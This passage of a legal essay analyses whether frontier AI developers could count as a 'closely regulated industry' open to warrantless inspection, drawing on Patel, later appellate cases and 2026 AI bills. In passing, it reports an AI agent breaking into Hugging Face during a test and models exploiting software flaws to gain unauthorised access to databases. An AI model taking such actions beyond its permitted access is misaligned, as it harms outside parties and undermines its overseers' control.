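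Justice Scalia was only half right about the limits on officers. He noted that ten searches a day would satisfy a rule requiring at least four a year, so the mine and junkyard laws gave no more protection against repeated visits than the hotel ordinance did. This is a fair criticism of the junkyard law, which set no number. But the mine law required inspectors to visit every mine, which removed much of their choice about whom to search, and the hotel ordinance had no such requirement. The hotel ordinance was, however, the narrowest of the three laws in scope, because officers could look only at the register, in or near a public part of the building.

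Justice Alito, joined by Thomas, objected to striking down the whole provision, which he said was 116 years old. He gave five examples of lawful uses, including cases where officers have a warrant but the operator hides the register, where they are looking for a kidnapper who is about to kill his victim, and where the owner agrees to an inspection but a dishonest employee refuses to hand over the book. Alito would have let courts block only the unconstitutional uses. Sotomayor answered that in such cases the police get their authority from another source, and that California already punished obstruction. Alito replied that the state law might not reach an operator who merely refused to say where the register was. He may have been right, but a city can close that gap with a narrower law. Leaving the ordinance in force would have kept every operator under threat of arrest until someone brought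 a separate case.

### Google's brief

Google, which now trains frontier AI models, filed a brief supporting the motel operators in January 2015 because it was worried about its users' data. It described how a government might combine two doctrines. Officials would first order a business to collect information from its customers. The customers could not object, because under the third-party doctrine a person who hands information to a company loses Fourth Amendment protection for it. Officials would then argue that the business could not object either, because the information is not about the business. Google warned that this reasoning could reach email providers, since criminals use email just as they use hotels.

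Google answered that a business has its own privacy interest in what customers entrust to it, because customer information is commercially valuable and customers leave companies they do not trust. It cited press reports that the American cloud-computing industry might lose between $35 billion and $180 billion after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. It added that requiring a business to keep a record does not make the record government property.

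Los Angeles had relied on the register ordinance as evidence that hotels were closely regulated. Google's brief called this "entirely circular", since any law that ordered warrantless inspections would then justify itself. The majority later touched on the same point when it wrote that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. The brief also warned that internet and telecommunications services were subject to broad regulation too, and argued that crime at some hotels could not justify searching all of them. Sotomayor cited it when she wrote that a broad reading of the exception would leave hardly any business outside it.

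Google observed that all four recognised industries posed a potential danger to the public, but put more weight on the pattern of regulation in each, which it said left owners unable to expect privacy. A company trying to stay outside the exception might prefer that emphasis, because it can be easier to show that an industry is lightly regulated than that its product is safe.

### Four readings of "closely regulated"

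The Supreme Court's opinions support at least four readings of the phrase, which can be called the danger, history, density and notice readings.

On the danger reading, an industry counts as closely regulated only if its normal operation threatens the public. *Patel* supports this reading in its passage on "clear and significant risk" and in the footnote. *Dewey* also supports it, because Marshall stressed the hazards of mining and chose nuclear power as his example of a new industry. On the day *Patel* was decided, Little concluded that only intrinsically dangerous industries now escape precompliance review. The main evidence against the danger reading is that the earlier opinions mostly discussed owners' expectations. Wayne LaFave's treatise on search and seizure, which the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), says that *Patel* departed from a "previous common assumption"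 that risk was not the question.

On the history reading, an industry is closely regulated if officials have supervised it for a long time. *Colonnade* rests almost entirely on this reading. In *Barlow's*, White wrote of industries with "such a history of government oversight" that owners could not reasonably expect privacy, and Sotomayor quoted those words when she introduced the four industries. Blackmun relied on 140 years of junk-shop regulation in *Burger*. *Dewey* and the gun case, *Biswell*, count against making history a requirement.

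Density depends on how many rules there are, how detailed they are, and how closely they target the industry. The usual authority is Marshall's phrase about the "pervasiveness and regularity" of regulation. *Patel* added that the scheme must distinguish the industry from numerous other businesses. On this view, tax, employment and consumer law would count for little, however extensive, because they apply to every company. *Burger* again poses a difficulty, because a handful of rules was enough in that case.

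Under the notice reading, the test is whether an owner "cannot help but be aware" that inspectors will come. White's opinion in *Biswell* supports this reading, as do *Dewey*, *Burger* and Scalia's dissent in *Patel*. Its weakness, as Google pointed out, is that it is circular, because any inspection law gives owners notice of inspections.

*Patel* can be read as an attempt to solve this problem by requiring the notice to come from something other than the inspection law. The other three readings then become kinds of evidence that owners had notice. Owners have reason to expect inspectors if their trade has a long history of inspection, has dense rules of its own, or is dangerous. The Tenth Circuit explains the role of danger this way, reasoning that people who engage in dangerous activities can expect more intrusive regulation. In that court's view, danger can therefore count for the government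 as well as against it. A new industry that presents a substantial new threat might qualify as closely regulated without any such history.

Courts disagree about whether an industry can count as closely regulated without evidence that it is dangerous. According to the Tenth Circuit, the Fifth, Sixth and Seventh Circuits treat danger as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

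### How the readings have fared since 2015

The first important test of *Patel* involved pornography. Federal laws of 1988 and 2006, meant to keep children out of sexually explicit films and photographs, require producers to check each performer's identity document. Producers must also keep records of names and birthdates and make them available for inspection "at all reasonable times", according to Justia's *Free Speech Coal., Inc. v. Att'y Gen. of the United States* (2016). In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States* (2016), the Third Circuit reconsidered the scheme in light of *Patel* and held that the industry was not closely regulated. The case note *Porn industry is not a “closely regulated industry”* explains that the industry lacked both a longstanding history of regulation and pervasive regulation. Courthouse News quotes the judges as saying that the making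 of sexually explicit expression was "better characterized by its lack of regulation".

The court therefore decided that case on the history and density readings, and the seriousness of child abuse was not enough for the government to win. FBI agents had testified that producers would struggle to put together false records at short notice, which weakened the argument for surprise inspections. The court also doubted that the government could create a reduced expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections", particularly in an industry that had existed long before the law. Google made the same objection, which applies to any established business that a legislature decides to start inspecting.

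In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a case in which Texas Medical Board investigators had arrived at a doctor's office with a subpoena demanding patients' records immediately, leaving the doctor no time to seek review. The court held that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, because although doctors need licences and work under many rules, they have no comparable history of warrantless searches. The investigators nevertheless escaped liability because the law had not been clear enough when they acted. The decision is best known for its four factors, which the Tenth Circuit later adopted: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, the extent of the regulation, whether other jurisdictions regulate in a similar way, and whether the industry "would pose a threat to the public welfare if left unregulated".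 Under this test, courts weigh danger to the public but do not require it.

In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled against the owner of Lavender Massage, a business in the Los Angeles suburbs. He had complained that city officials entered three times in February 2018, without consent or a court order, and searched non-public areas for violations of his permit. The judges held that California's massage industry is closely regulated and called the state's Massage Therapy Act of 2014 "a textbook application" of the doctrine. The Act controls who may give massages, what they may wear and which parts of the body they may touch. A city ordinance and a permit with 16 conditions added rules on opening hours, cleanliness and advertising. A state appeals court had also found the industry closely regulated in 1985, so owners had had decades of warning.

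The Ninth Circuit considered prostitution and human trafficking only as the government's substantial interest, without asking whether massage is intrinsically dangerous. Los Angeles had cited the same harms for hotels, so if danger is the test, it is difficult to see why a massage parlour should qualify when a motel did not. The Ninth Circuit distinguished *Patel* on the ground that the Supreme Court had long given hotels strong Fourth Amendment protection, but the cases it listed were mostly about guests' privacy in their rooms, and *Patel* was about an owner's register. The better explanation is that massage was more densely regulated. California's rules for massage businesses were detailed and aimed at that trade, while the *Patel* majority saw the rules for Los Angeles hotels as a miscellaneous collection.

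### The Kansas kennels

The fullest application of the four factors came in a dispute over kennel inspections in Kansas. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs for their owners on the homestead where he lives. Under the Kansas Pet Animal Act, accepting a kennel licence counts as consent to inspection, and since 2018 the law has forbidden inspectors to give notice of routine visits. If nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes, the state charges $200. An owner who refuses an inspection can lose the licence.

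Judge Kathryn Vratil dismissed the couple's suit in 2023, applying the notice reading in its simplest form. She called kennels a "pervasively regulated activity" and noted that Johnson had known for more than 22 years that inspectors would come, Courthouse News reported. In June 2024 the Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Kansas, sent the Fourth Amendment claims back to her for closer review.

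The outcome depended heavily on how the court defined the industry. Kansas wanted to treat all businesses that house animals alike, and federal law has regulated animal dealers since 1966. The appeals judges limited the question to boarding and training kennels, because their customers own the dogs and will complain if someone mistreats the animals. They contrasted the quarry owner in *Dewey* with charter-boat operators who won in the Fifth Circuit in 2023. The quarry owner had failed to separate himself from mining in general, because the only difference he could show was that quarries were regulated later. The charter-boat operators had challenged a rule requiring them to carry devices that reported their location to the government. The Fifth Circuit refused to group them with commercial fishing, because the law treated the two separately and charter boats took a tiny share of the catch.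 It warned against defining an industry "at too high a level of generality".

With the industry defined narrowly, the Tenth Circuit found little support for Kansas's position. The state had allowed warrantless inspection of these kennels for 33 years, but the judges gave this no particular weight compared with the 140 years in *Burger*. The rules on housing, feeding, cleaning and veterinary care were detailed, which favoured the state. But the judges surveyed other states' laws and found that only nine let officials make unannounced, warrantless, routine visits to boarding or training kennels, whereas Blackmun had cited 38 state statutes on junkyards in *Burger*. The survey let the judges assess notice without relying on the Kansas inspection law, since an owner who looked at other states' laws would not have expected such visits.

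Back in Kansas, Vratil held a trial on largely agreed facts and reversed her earlier view, finding that kennels were not closely regulated. Her ruling of 11 June 2025 appears in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). Only the detail of the regulations favoured the state. The history of regulation was short, few states had similar laws, and Kansas conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous. The state argued that kennels could spread disease, but its inspectors did not test or treat animals, and veterinarians already visited the kennels every year. Vratil thought that such concerns could make almost any industry closely regulated. She also found that the scheme would fail the Burger test, because the state had not shown a real need for surprise inspections and the parties agreed that an inspector could sometimes get a warrant in 15 minutes.

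Vratil permanently barred routine surprise inspections of boarding and training kennels. The state may still inspect before issuing a first licence, after a complaint or with an administrative warrant, and her order does not affect breeders or pet shops. *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*, from the farming news site AgWeb, reports that Kansas officials said they were complying. Johnson won even though he had known about the inspections throughout, so in the Tenth Circuit an owner's knowledge that a particular law allows inspections is not enough to justify them without a warrant.

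### Trip records in New York

The latest dispute concerns mandatory reports rather than on-site inspections. New York City requires companies that dispatch for-hire cars to report their trips every month, including pickup and drop-off times and locations. Wheely, a car service, challenged the rules together with two local affiliates. On 10 April 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city, as Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reported. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports the company, says in its summary, *Wheely v. City of New York*, that she found the for-hire vehicle industry to be closely regulated.

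Wheely appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The arguments closely follow the four readings. Wheely contends that many of the rules on hired cars apply to every business in the city and that the specific ones are too few, an argument about density. It also says that New York has no tradition of seizing such data without a warrant and that no other rules match these. It asks the court to treat its kind of service separately from taxis and the largest ride-hailing companies, much as Johnson separated his kennel from breeders.

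The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes what it sees as agency overreach, asserts in *NCLA Tells Second Circuit* that the Supreme Court requires an industry to be both "intrinsically dangerous" and "pervasively regulated". This is a possible reading of *Patel* but not an established one, since several appeals courts treat danger only as a factor. If the Second Circuit adopted it, New York would have to show that carrying passengers poses a serious risk to the public. If the court instead focused on how extensively the industry is regulated, the city's case would be considerably stronger, because hired cars need their own licences and have their own regulator.

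The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), a privacy group, separately argues that even in a closely regulated industry, the city does not need exact coordinates to deal with tired drivers. Wheely could win on that objection under the Burger test without any ruling on what "closely regulated" means.

### Have lower courts stretched the exception?

Critics say that the exception was extended beyond its limits long ago. AgWeb's *Property Owner Fights Government’s Warrantless Search Power* quotes an opponent of the Kansas inspections, who said that governments had used the exception increasingly since the mid-1980s and that it had become "a blank check". Scalia's list of closely regulated businesses, which includes barbershops and rabbit dealers, is probably the best evidence for this complaint, though he compiled it to show that hotels also qualified. The Ninth Circuit alone has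 treated salmon fishing, family day care, veterinary drugs, foreign trade zones and commercial trucking as closely regulated. Few of these resemble guns or mines, and if the danger reading is correct, several of the decisions look wrong.

Some appeals courts have replied that *Patel* left those precedents standing. The Ninth Circuit told the owner of the massage business that he had cited no authority suggesting that *Patel* had "detonated" the long line of cases extending the exception. It pointed to appeals courts that had kept finding industries closely regulated after 2015, including precious metals dealing, commercial trucking and gambling machines. In the precious metals case, the Sixth Circuit accepted that *Patel* had clarified *Burger* but declined to read it as a new restriction.

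The reply is correct as a matter of precedent. The majority in *Patel* did not disapprove any of the decisions on Scalia's list, and a lower court normally follows its own earlier rulings until a higher court rejects them. But the majority did not endorse the decisions either, and it described the exception as narrow knowing that the dissent had listed them. The argument also helps only governments that already have a favourable precedent. California could cite a 1985 ruling on massage parlours, but Kansas had no such ruling on boarding kennels and had to persuade the judges without one, when *Patel* was the Supreme Court's most recent decision on the exception.

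## Whether frontier AI development is, or could be made, closely regulated

A court deciding whether frontier AI developers are closely regulated would begin with the rules that apply to them and to few other companies. As of December 2026 there are few such rules. State legislatures wrote nearly all of them, and the oldest has been in force for eleven months. They mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report on new models and give notice of accidents.

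### The rules in December 2026

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every covered developer must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

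SB 53 does not give officials a right to enter a developer's offices or data centres. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Without a right of entry, those bodies must rely on documents or the company's cooperation.

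New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News, in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026), and Mondaq, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has a related law, SB 315. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, but does not suggest that either state sends inspectors to developers' premises.

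Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the private organisations and auditors that examine AI systems. They are only indirectly relevant here, because a rule about who may audit a developer mainly burdens the auditor and does not authorise state officials to enter the developer's premises.

These state rules are also unstable. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A government lawyer arguing that state law has put developers on notice of close supervision would have to explain why the federal government was challenging that supervision.

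At the federal level, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not regulation, because no legislature or agency adopted it, it binds only the companies that signed, and nobody can sue or fine a company that ignores it. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Government officials could lawfully search a company that consented, but agreeing to hire an auditor is not consent to a government inspection.

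### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a 2026 House bill led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
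|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; commission a yearly outside audit; register and pay a fee; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
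| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which must report at least every six months |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Every tier requires a training run of a minimum size, so the bill would not cover a company that built a dangerous model with less computing power.

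Registration would apply from the large tier upwards. A year after enactment, such a company "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it had filed a current disclosure statement and paid the fee. The statement, renewed every year, would list the company's names, offices, major owners and three points of contact. Operating without one would cost $10,000 a day. Registration would therefore be a condition of doing business, as it was for Joseph Burger's junkyard, but it would fall well short of a licence. A gun dealer can be put out of business by losing his licence, whereas the bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete and accurate statement.

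The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A model must have contributed in a specified way, such as by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

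On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The company would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the application. The provisional order would lapse on day 45, so if the company applied on the last day and the decision took the full 30 days, the Secretary would have about five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh findings. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final, so a company might have to stop work on a model for more than six weeks before a court could hear its case. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

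The bill gives no official a right to enter premises, either to look for danger or to check that a company has obeyed an order, even though an order to stop using a model internally would be hard to check from outside. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could instead request the IVO's unredacted report and the material behind it. The IVO section's list of violations that carry daily fines does not include refusing such a request, so a company that refused would apparently face a suit for an injunction first. That suit would give the company the review by a neutral decision-maker that *Patel* made the default. The bill therefore seems to work without the closely regulated exception, whether or not its sponsors had the Fourth Amendment in mind.

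The bill is a long way from becoming law. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 and the House sent it to the Committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan recorded no later action as of September. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counted eleven co-sponsors from both parties in November. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

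The bill will probably come back in a different form. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The original would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of that version, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The rewrite would displace only weaker state laws, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. As of late November, Trahan had published an outline but no bill text.

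### Would any rival bill create government inspectors?

None of the competing proposals, as their sponsors and the press have described them, would create a body of government inspectors with a right to visit developers unannounced. Most would rely on private evaluators and shutdown powers, much as the FRONTIER Act does.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to notify the department of a covered incident, after which it could order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill followed an incident in which an agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing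 AI models, during an OpenAI test. The bill might not have covered that break-in, because its definition of an incident excludes events inside structured tests and it applies only to systems that companies offer to others.

The SAFE AI Act, a planned bipartisan bill from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency powers. In the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", which seems to mean an auditor. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review developers, and that only a federal judge could halt a model, at the department's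 request.

The nearest proposal to government inspection is a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Developers of the most powerful systems would have to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for refusing, and shows no action on the bill since it was referred to a Senate committee in September 2025. Developers would send their models to the government instead of receiving inspectors, an arrangement that resembles the pre-release licensing checks the Supreme Court declined to question in 1967. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. MIRI's *The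 Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis from a research institute that favours strict limits on advanced AI, notes that the plan could recommend licensing, monitoring or a new agency. Congress would have to pass another law to adopt those recommendations.

Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go furthest, if it ever became a bill. The framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), is modelled on the oversight of national banks. Every AI company would need a charter to operate, renewable every ten years, and companies worth $1 billion or more would need congressional approval. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities. Bank owners expect examiners, so a similar charter would bring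 AI much closer to being closely regulated. But the framework does not yet define "AI company", so it could hardly support an exception that depends on distinguishing one industry from others.

### Danger

Under the danger reading, an industry is closely regulated only if its ordinary operation threatens the public. This reading gives the government its best argument, which depends very little on what legislatures have done. The *Patel* majority thought hotels failed this test because criminals use practically any commercial premises. Some of the risk from AI also comes from criminals using someone else's business, as when a customer asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

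In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the harm came from the developer's own testing, and no outside criminal was involved. That makes it a hazard of the work itself, more like gas in a mine than a drug deal in a motel room. Ziosi mentions other hazards of this kind, including models that have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

A developer would reply that the worst dangers are still only predicted. Baker Botts notes that, according to the incident reports the leading developers had disclosed by November 2026, nothing had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Mines, by contrast, had killed people for generations before Congress sent inspectors into them. But the Court has never required a catastrophe. Car theft was enough in *Burger*, and the risk of guns passing into the wrong hands was enough in *Biswell*.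 A court applying the danger reading would probably find it met on present facts, though a judge who thought of AI mainly as office software could decide otherwise.

Passing the FRONTIER Act would help the government's case a little. Congress would have written into law its judgment that these models could kill dozens of people, and would have given a cabinet secretary the power to stop them. But the bill has no findings section, and its sponsors ought to add one, because the Senate committee's statement about mines helped the government in *Dewey*.

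### History

If the exception depends on an industry's history of regulation, the government loses, and the FRONTIER Act would not change that, because nobody has ever routinely inspected AI developers. The only way around this would be Justice Blackmun's method in *Burger*, where he treated car dismantling as a branch of the much older junk trade. AI's parent trade would presumably be software or computing, and officials have never routinely inspected software companies. Grouping AI with its parent trade would therefore weaken the government's case, since a court could say of AI what the Third Circuit said of pornography, that it was better characterised by its lack of regulation.

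An AI inspection statute passed in 2027 would have no history of warrantless inspections behind it. The Tenth Circuit gave no particular weight to 33 years of such inspections at Kansas kennels, and the AI statute would not have a record that long until 2060.

### Density

The FRONTIER Act would have its greatest effect on density, the number and detail of the rules aimed at an industry. Existing law already helps the government in one respect, because the state statutes apply to frontier developers and almost nobody else, while most of the hotel rules in *Patel* were versions of rules that bind every business. Under *Burger*, the government has a respectable case. A large developer in New York and California must register, publish a framework, report on each model and disclose incidents, which is roughly as much as New York required of a car dismantler.

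But these laws govern what a company discloses. The company still decides how to train a model, how to test it and when to stop, and it writes the framework it must follow. The standards in *Dewey*, by contrast, regulated how operators ran their mines. After *Patel*, a court would probably hold that current law is not extensive enough to make frontier AI development a closely regulated industry.

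If the FRONTIER Act passed, whether a developer was closely regulated would depend on its tier. A company in the lowest tier would publish a report with each model and notify the government of serious incidents. That is less than health departments require of restaurants, and a court should not call it close regulation. A very large developer would have to register, pay fees, follow a framework that met federal minimum requirements, undergo a yearly audit, keep a licensed assessor permanently engaged, and answer that assessor's recommendations within 14 days. It would also be subject to a standing power to shut its model down. This regulation is considerably denser than anything Joseph Burger faced. The large tier, which would require registration and an audit but no permanent assessor, could go either way.

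Much would also depend on rules that do not exist yet. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were only general principles, companies would still be writing their own rules. If they specified tests, security measures and thresholds for halting a training run, the regime would begin to resemble mine safety regulation.

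Some courts also compare how different jurisdictions regulate an industry, as the Tenth Circuit did in the kennel case. Under that approach, the original FRONTIER Act would weaken the case for any later inspection law, because displacing the state laws would remove the evidence that several legislatures had independently decided to supervise the industry. Trahan's rewrite would preserve that evidence. A uniform federal law is itself some evidence of close regulation, so losing the state laws might not be decisive.

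### Notice

A developer in December 2026 has no reason to expect a government inspector, because no frontier AI law provides for inspections. The government's case under present law therefore fails on the notice reading, where the test is whether owners "cannot help but be aware" of inspections.

The FRONTIER Act would not change this result. The largest companies would expect private assessors (IVOs) to review their records whenever the assessors asked, so the government might argue that these companies have little privacy left to protect. But the Court held in *Barlow's* that employees' access to a work area gave inspectors no right to enter it without a warrant. An assessor who is hired by the company and must follow its security rules is closer in that respect to an employee than to a federal agent.

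Congress could add an inspection power in a single sentence, and every developer would then know about it. But using that knowledge to justify warrantless inspection is the circular step that Google attacked, and similar knowledge did not defeat Johnson's challenge in the kennel case.

A court that weighs these considerations together, as the Tenth Circuit does, would rule against the government today because only the industry's danger favours inspection. The very large developers would present a close case if the FRONTIER Act were in force with an added inspection clause. Danger and the density of regulation would then favour inspection, history would count against it, and the comparison with other jurisdictions would depend on how much state law remained in force. Where the lawsuit is brought also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit,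 which upheld the massage parlour inspections largely because detailed rules were aimed at that one trade. Among the appeals courts that have ruled since 2015, the Ninth Circuit would probably be the most favourable to a dense federal scheme.

### The nuclear example

In *Dewey*, Justice Marshall rejected a test based only on how long an industry had been regulated, and used nuclear power as his example. He thought it absurd that an industry with such large safety problems could escape warrantless inspection "simply because of the recent vintage of regulation", however carefully Congress had designed the programme. The case was about a quarry, so his passing remark about nuclear power does not bind later courts. It is still the government's best authority for inspecting AI developers without a warrant, because it directly concerns a dangerous new technology.

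The American nuclear regime shows how thoroughly a government can regulate a young industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 first allowed private companies to own reactors, but it required them to have a licence and provided for inspections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent federal agency, took over licensing in 1975. An applicant must submit a detailed safety analysis of the plant. The licence includes technical specifications, which limit variables such as temperature and pressure and list the equipment that must be working before the reactor may run. A company that violates these specifications risks losing its licence.

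The Commission has also stationed full-time resident inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Its regulations require the company to give them office space and let them examine records, premises and activities. Once an inspector has shown identification and met the plant's security and radiation rules, the company must allow immediate access on the same terms as its regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The private nuclear industry was 27 years old when Marshall wrote in 1981.

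Congress could, it seems, apply this model to AI by requiring a licence to train the largest models, having an agency write technical standards for security and testing, and posting resident inspectors at the handful of companies that qualify. Developers could not claim to be surprised by inspections from officials who already worked in their buildings. A similar proposal would give private evaluators nearly the same access as resident inspectors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November 2026 that included independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the companies.

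One serious difficulty with the comparison with nuclear power is the order of events. Under a 1946 law, the government owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Private companies entered the field only after 1954, on terms that included inspection, so no reactor operator ever had a private, uninspected business. Nuclear operators therefore satisfy even the strict version of notice in *Barlow's*, under which owners consent to inspection by choosing the trade. AI developers, like the older quarry owners, were in business before the regulation arrived. Marshall's holding in *Dewey* covers businesses that predate their regulation, but his nuclear example does not involve one.

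The other difficulty is a lack of technical knowledge. Nuclear regulators could set limits for temperature and pressure because engineers understood what happened when a reactor exceeded them. No comparable limits exist for an AI model. Ziosi says policymakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed, and presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence first. If the science does not yet support detailed standards, a legislature will struggle to write the comprehensive and well-defined rules that impressed Marshall. The agency could still send inspectors, but without a standard to apply they would have to use their own judgment about what matters, which is the discretion that worried White about workplace inspections.

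This second objection will probably weaken as testing improves. The first will not, and a developer founded before any regulation will always be able to raise it. I still expect a court that follows *Dewey* to reject it, as the Supreme Court did there by eight votes to one.

### Can a legislature regulate its way past the warrant?

If dense regulation and danger are enough to make an industry closely regulated, Justice Stewart's warning in *Dewey* applies, because a legislature could shrink an owner's privacy just by adding rules. The objection is that a constitutional right means little if an ordinary statute can override it. This objection is especially strong for AI, because the public is alarmed and the companies are unpopular, so a legislature might regulate heavily without much thought for what each rule achieves.

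The Court in *Patel* left *Dewey* standing, so it did not adopt Stewart's view, but it did narrow the route in several ways. Under its approach, an inspection power cannot count toward its own justification. A court can apply this by crossing out the inspection clause and looking at what remains. A one-page state law that only allowed officers to enter any AI company and read its safety records would fail, because nothing would remain. A FRONTIER Act with an inspection clause added would still have its registration, framework rules, audits and emergency orders.

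Justice Sotomayor also discounted rules that bind most businesses, so a legislature could not make AI closely regulated by pointing to privacy law, employment law and data-centre building codes. It would need rules that only make sense for frontier models. Such rules are harder to write than a general licensing scheme, and the affected companies will fight them.

The requirement that a trade pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare" is the only one of these limits that a legislature cannot meet by passing more rules. Congress could regulate barbershops heavily, for example, but that would not make them dangerous. The requirement is a firm barrier to Stewart's scenario in an appeals court that treats danger as essential, but where a court treats danger as one factor, sufficiently extensive rules might outweigh its absence. Frontier AI is a poor test of this barrier because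 it is one of the few new industries that would probably meet the requirement.

*Patel* leaves one form of the manoeuvre open. The opinion does not address timing or motive, so Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act in 2027 as a disclosure law and add inspectors two years later, and the earlier rules would count fully towards closely regulated status. Congress could even enact those rules in order to justify later inspections, provided that they also served some other regulatory purpose. Critics of the exception will call that a loophole. A defender could answer that owners would have lower expectations of privacy after living under such a regime, and that a government willing to register, audit and if necessary shut down a whole industry has shown how seriously it takes the danger.

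## Whether inspections of AI developers would need to be a surprise

Even if a court found that the largest AI developers were closely regulated, an inspection law would still have to pass the Burger test. The test's first condition is a substantial government interest, which events in 2026 make easy to show. The second, that warrantless inspections be necessary, is much harder to meet, because the government has to show that inspectors need surprise and that they could not get it with a warrant.

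### The government's interest

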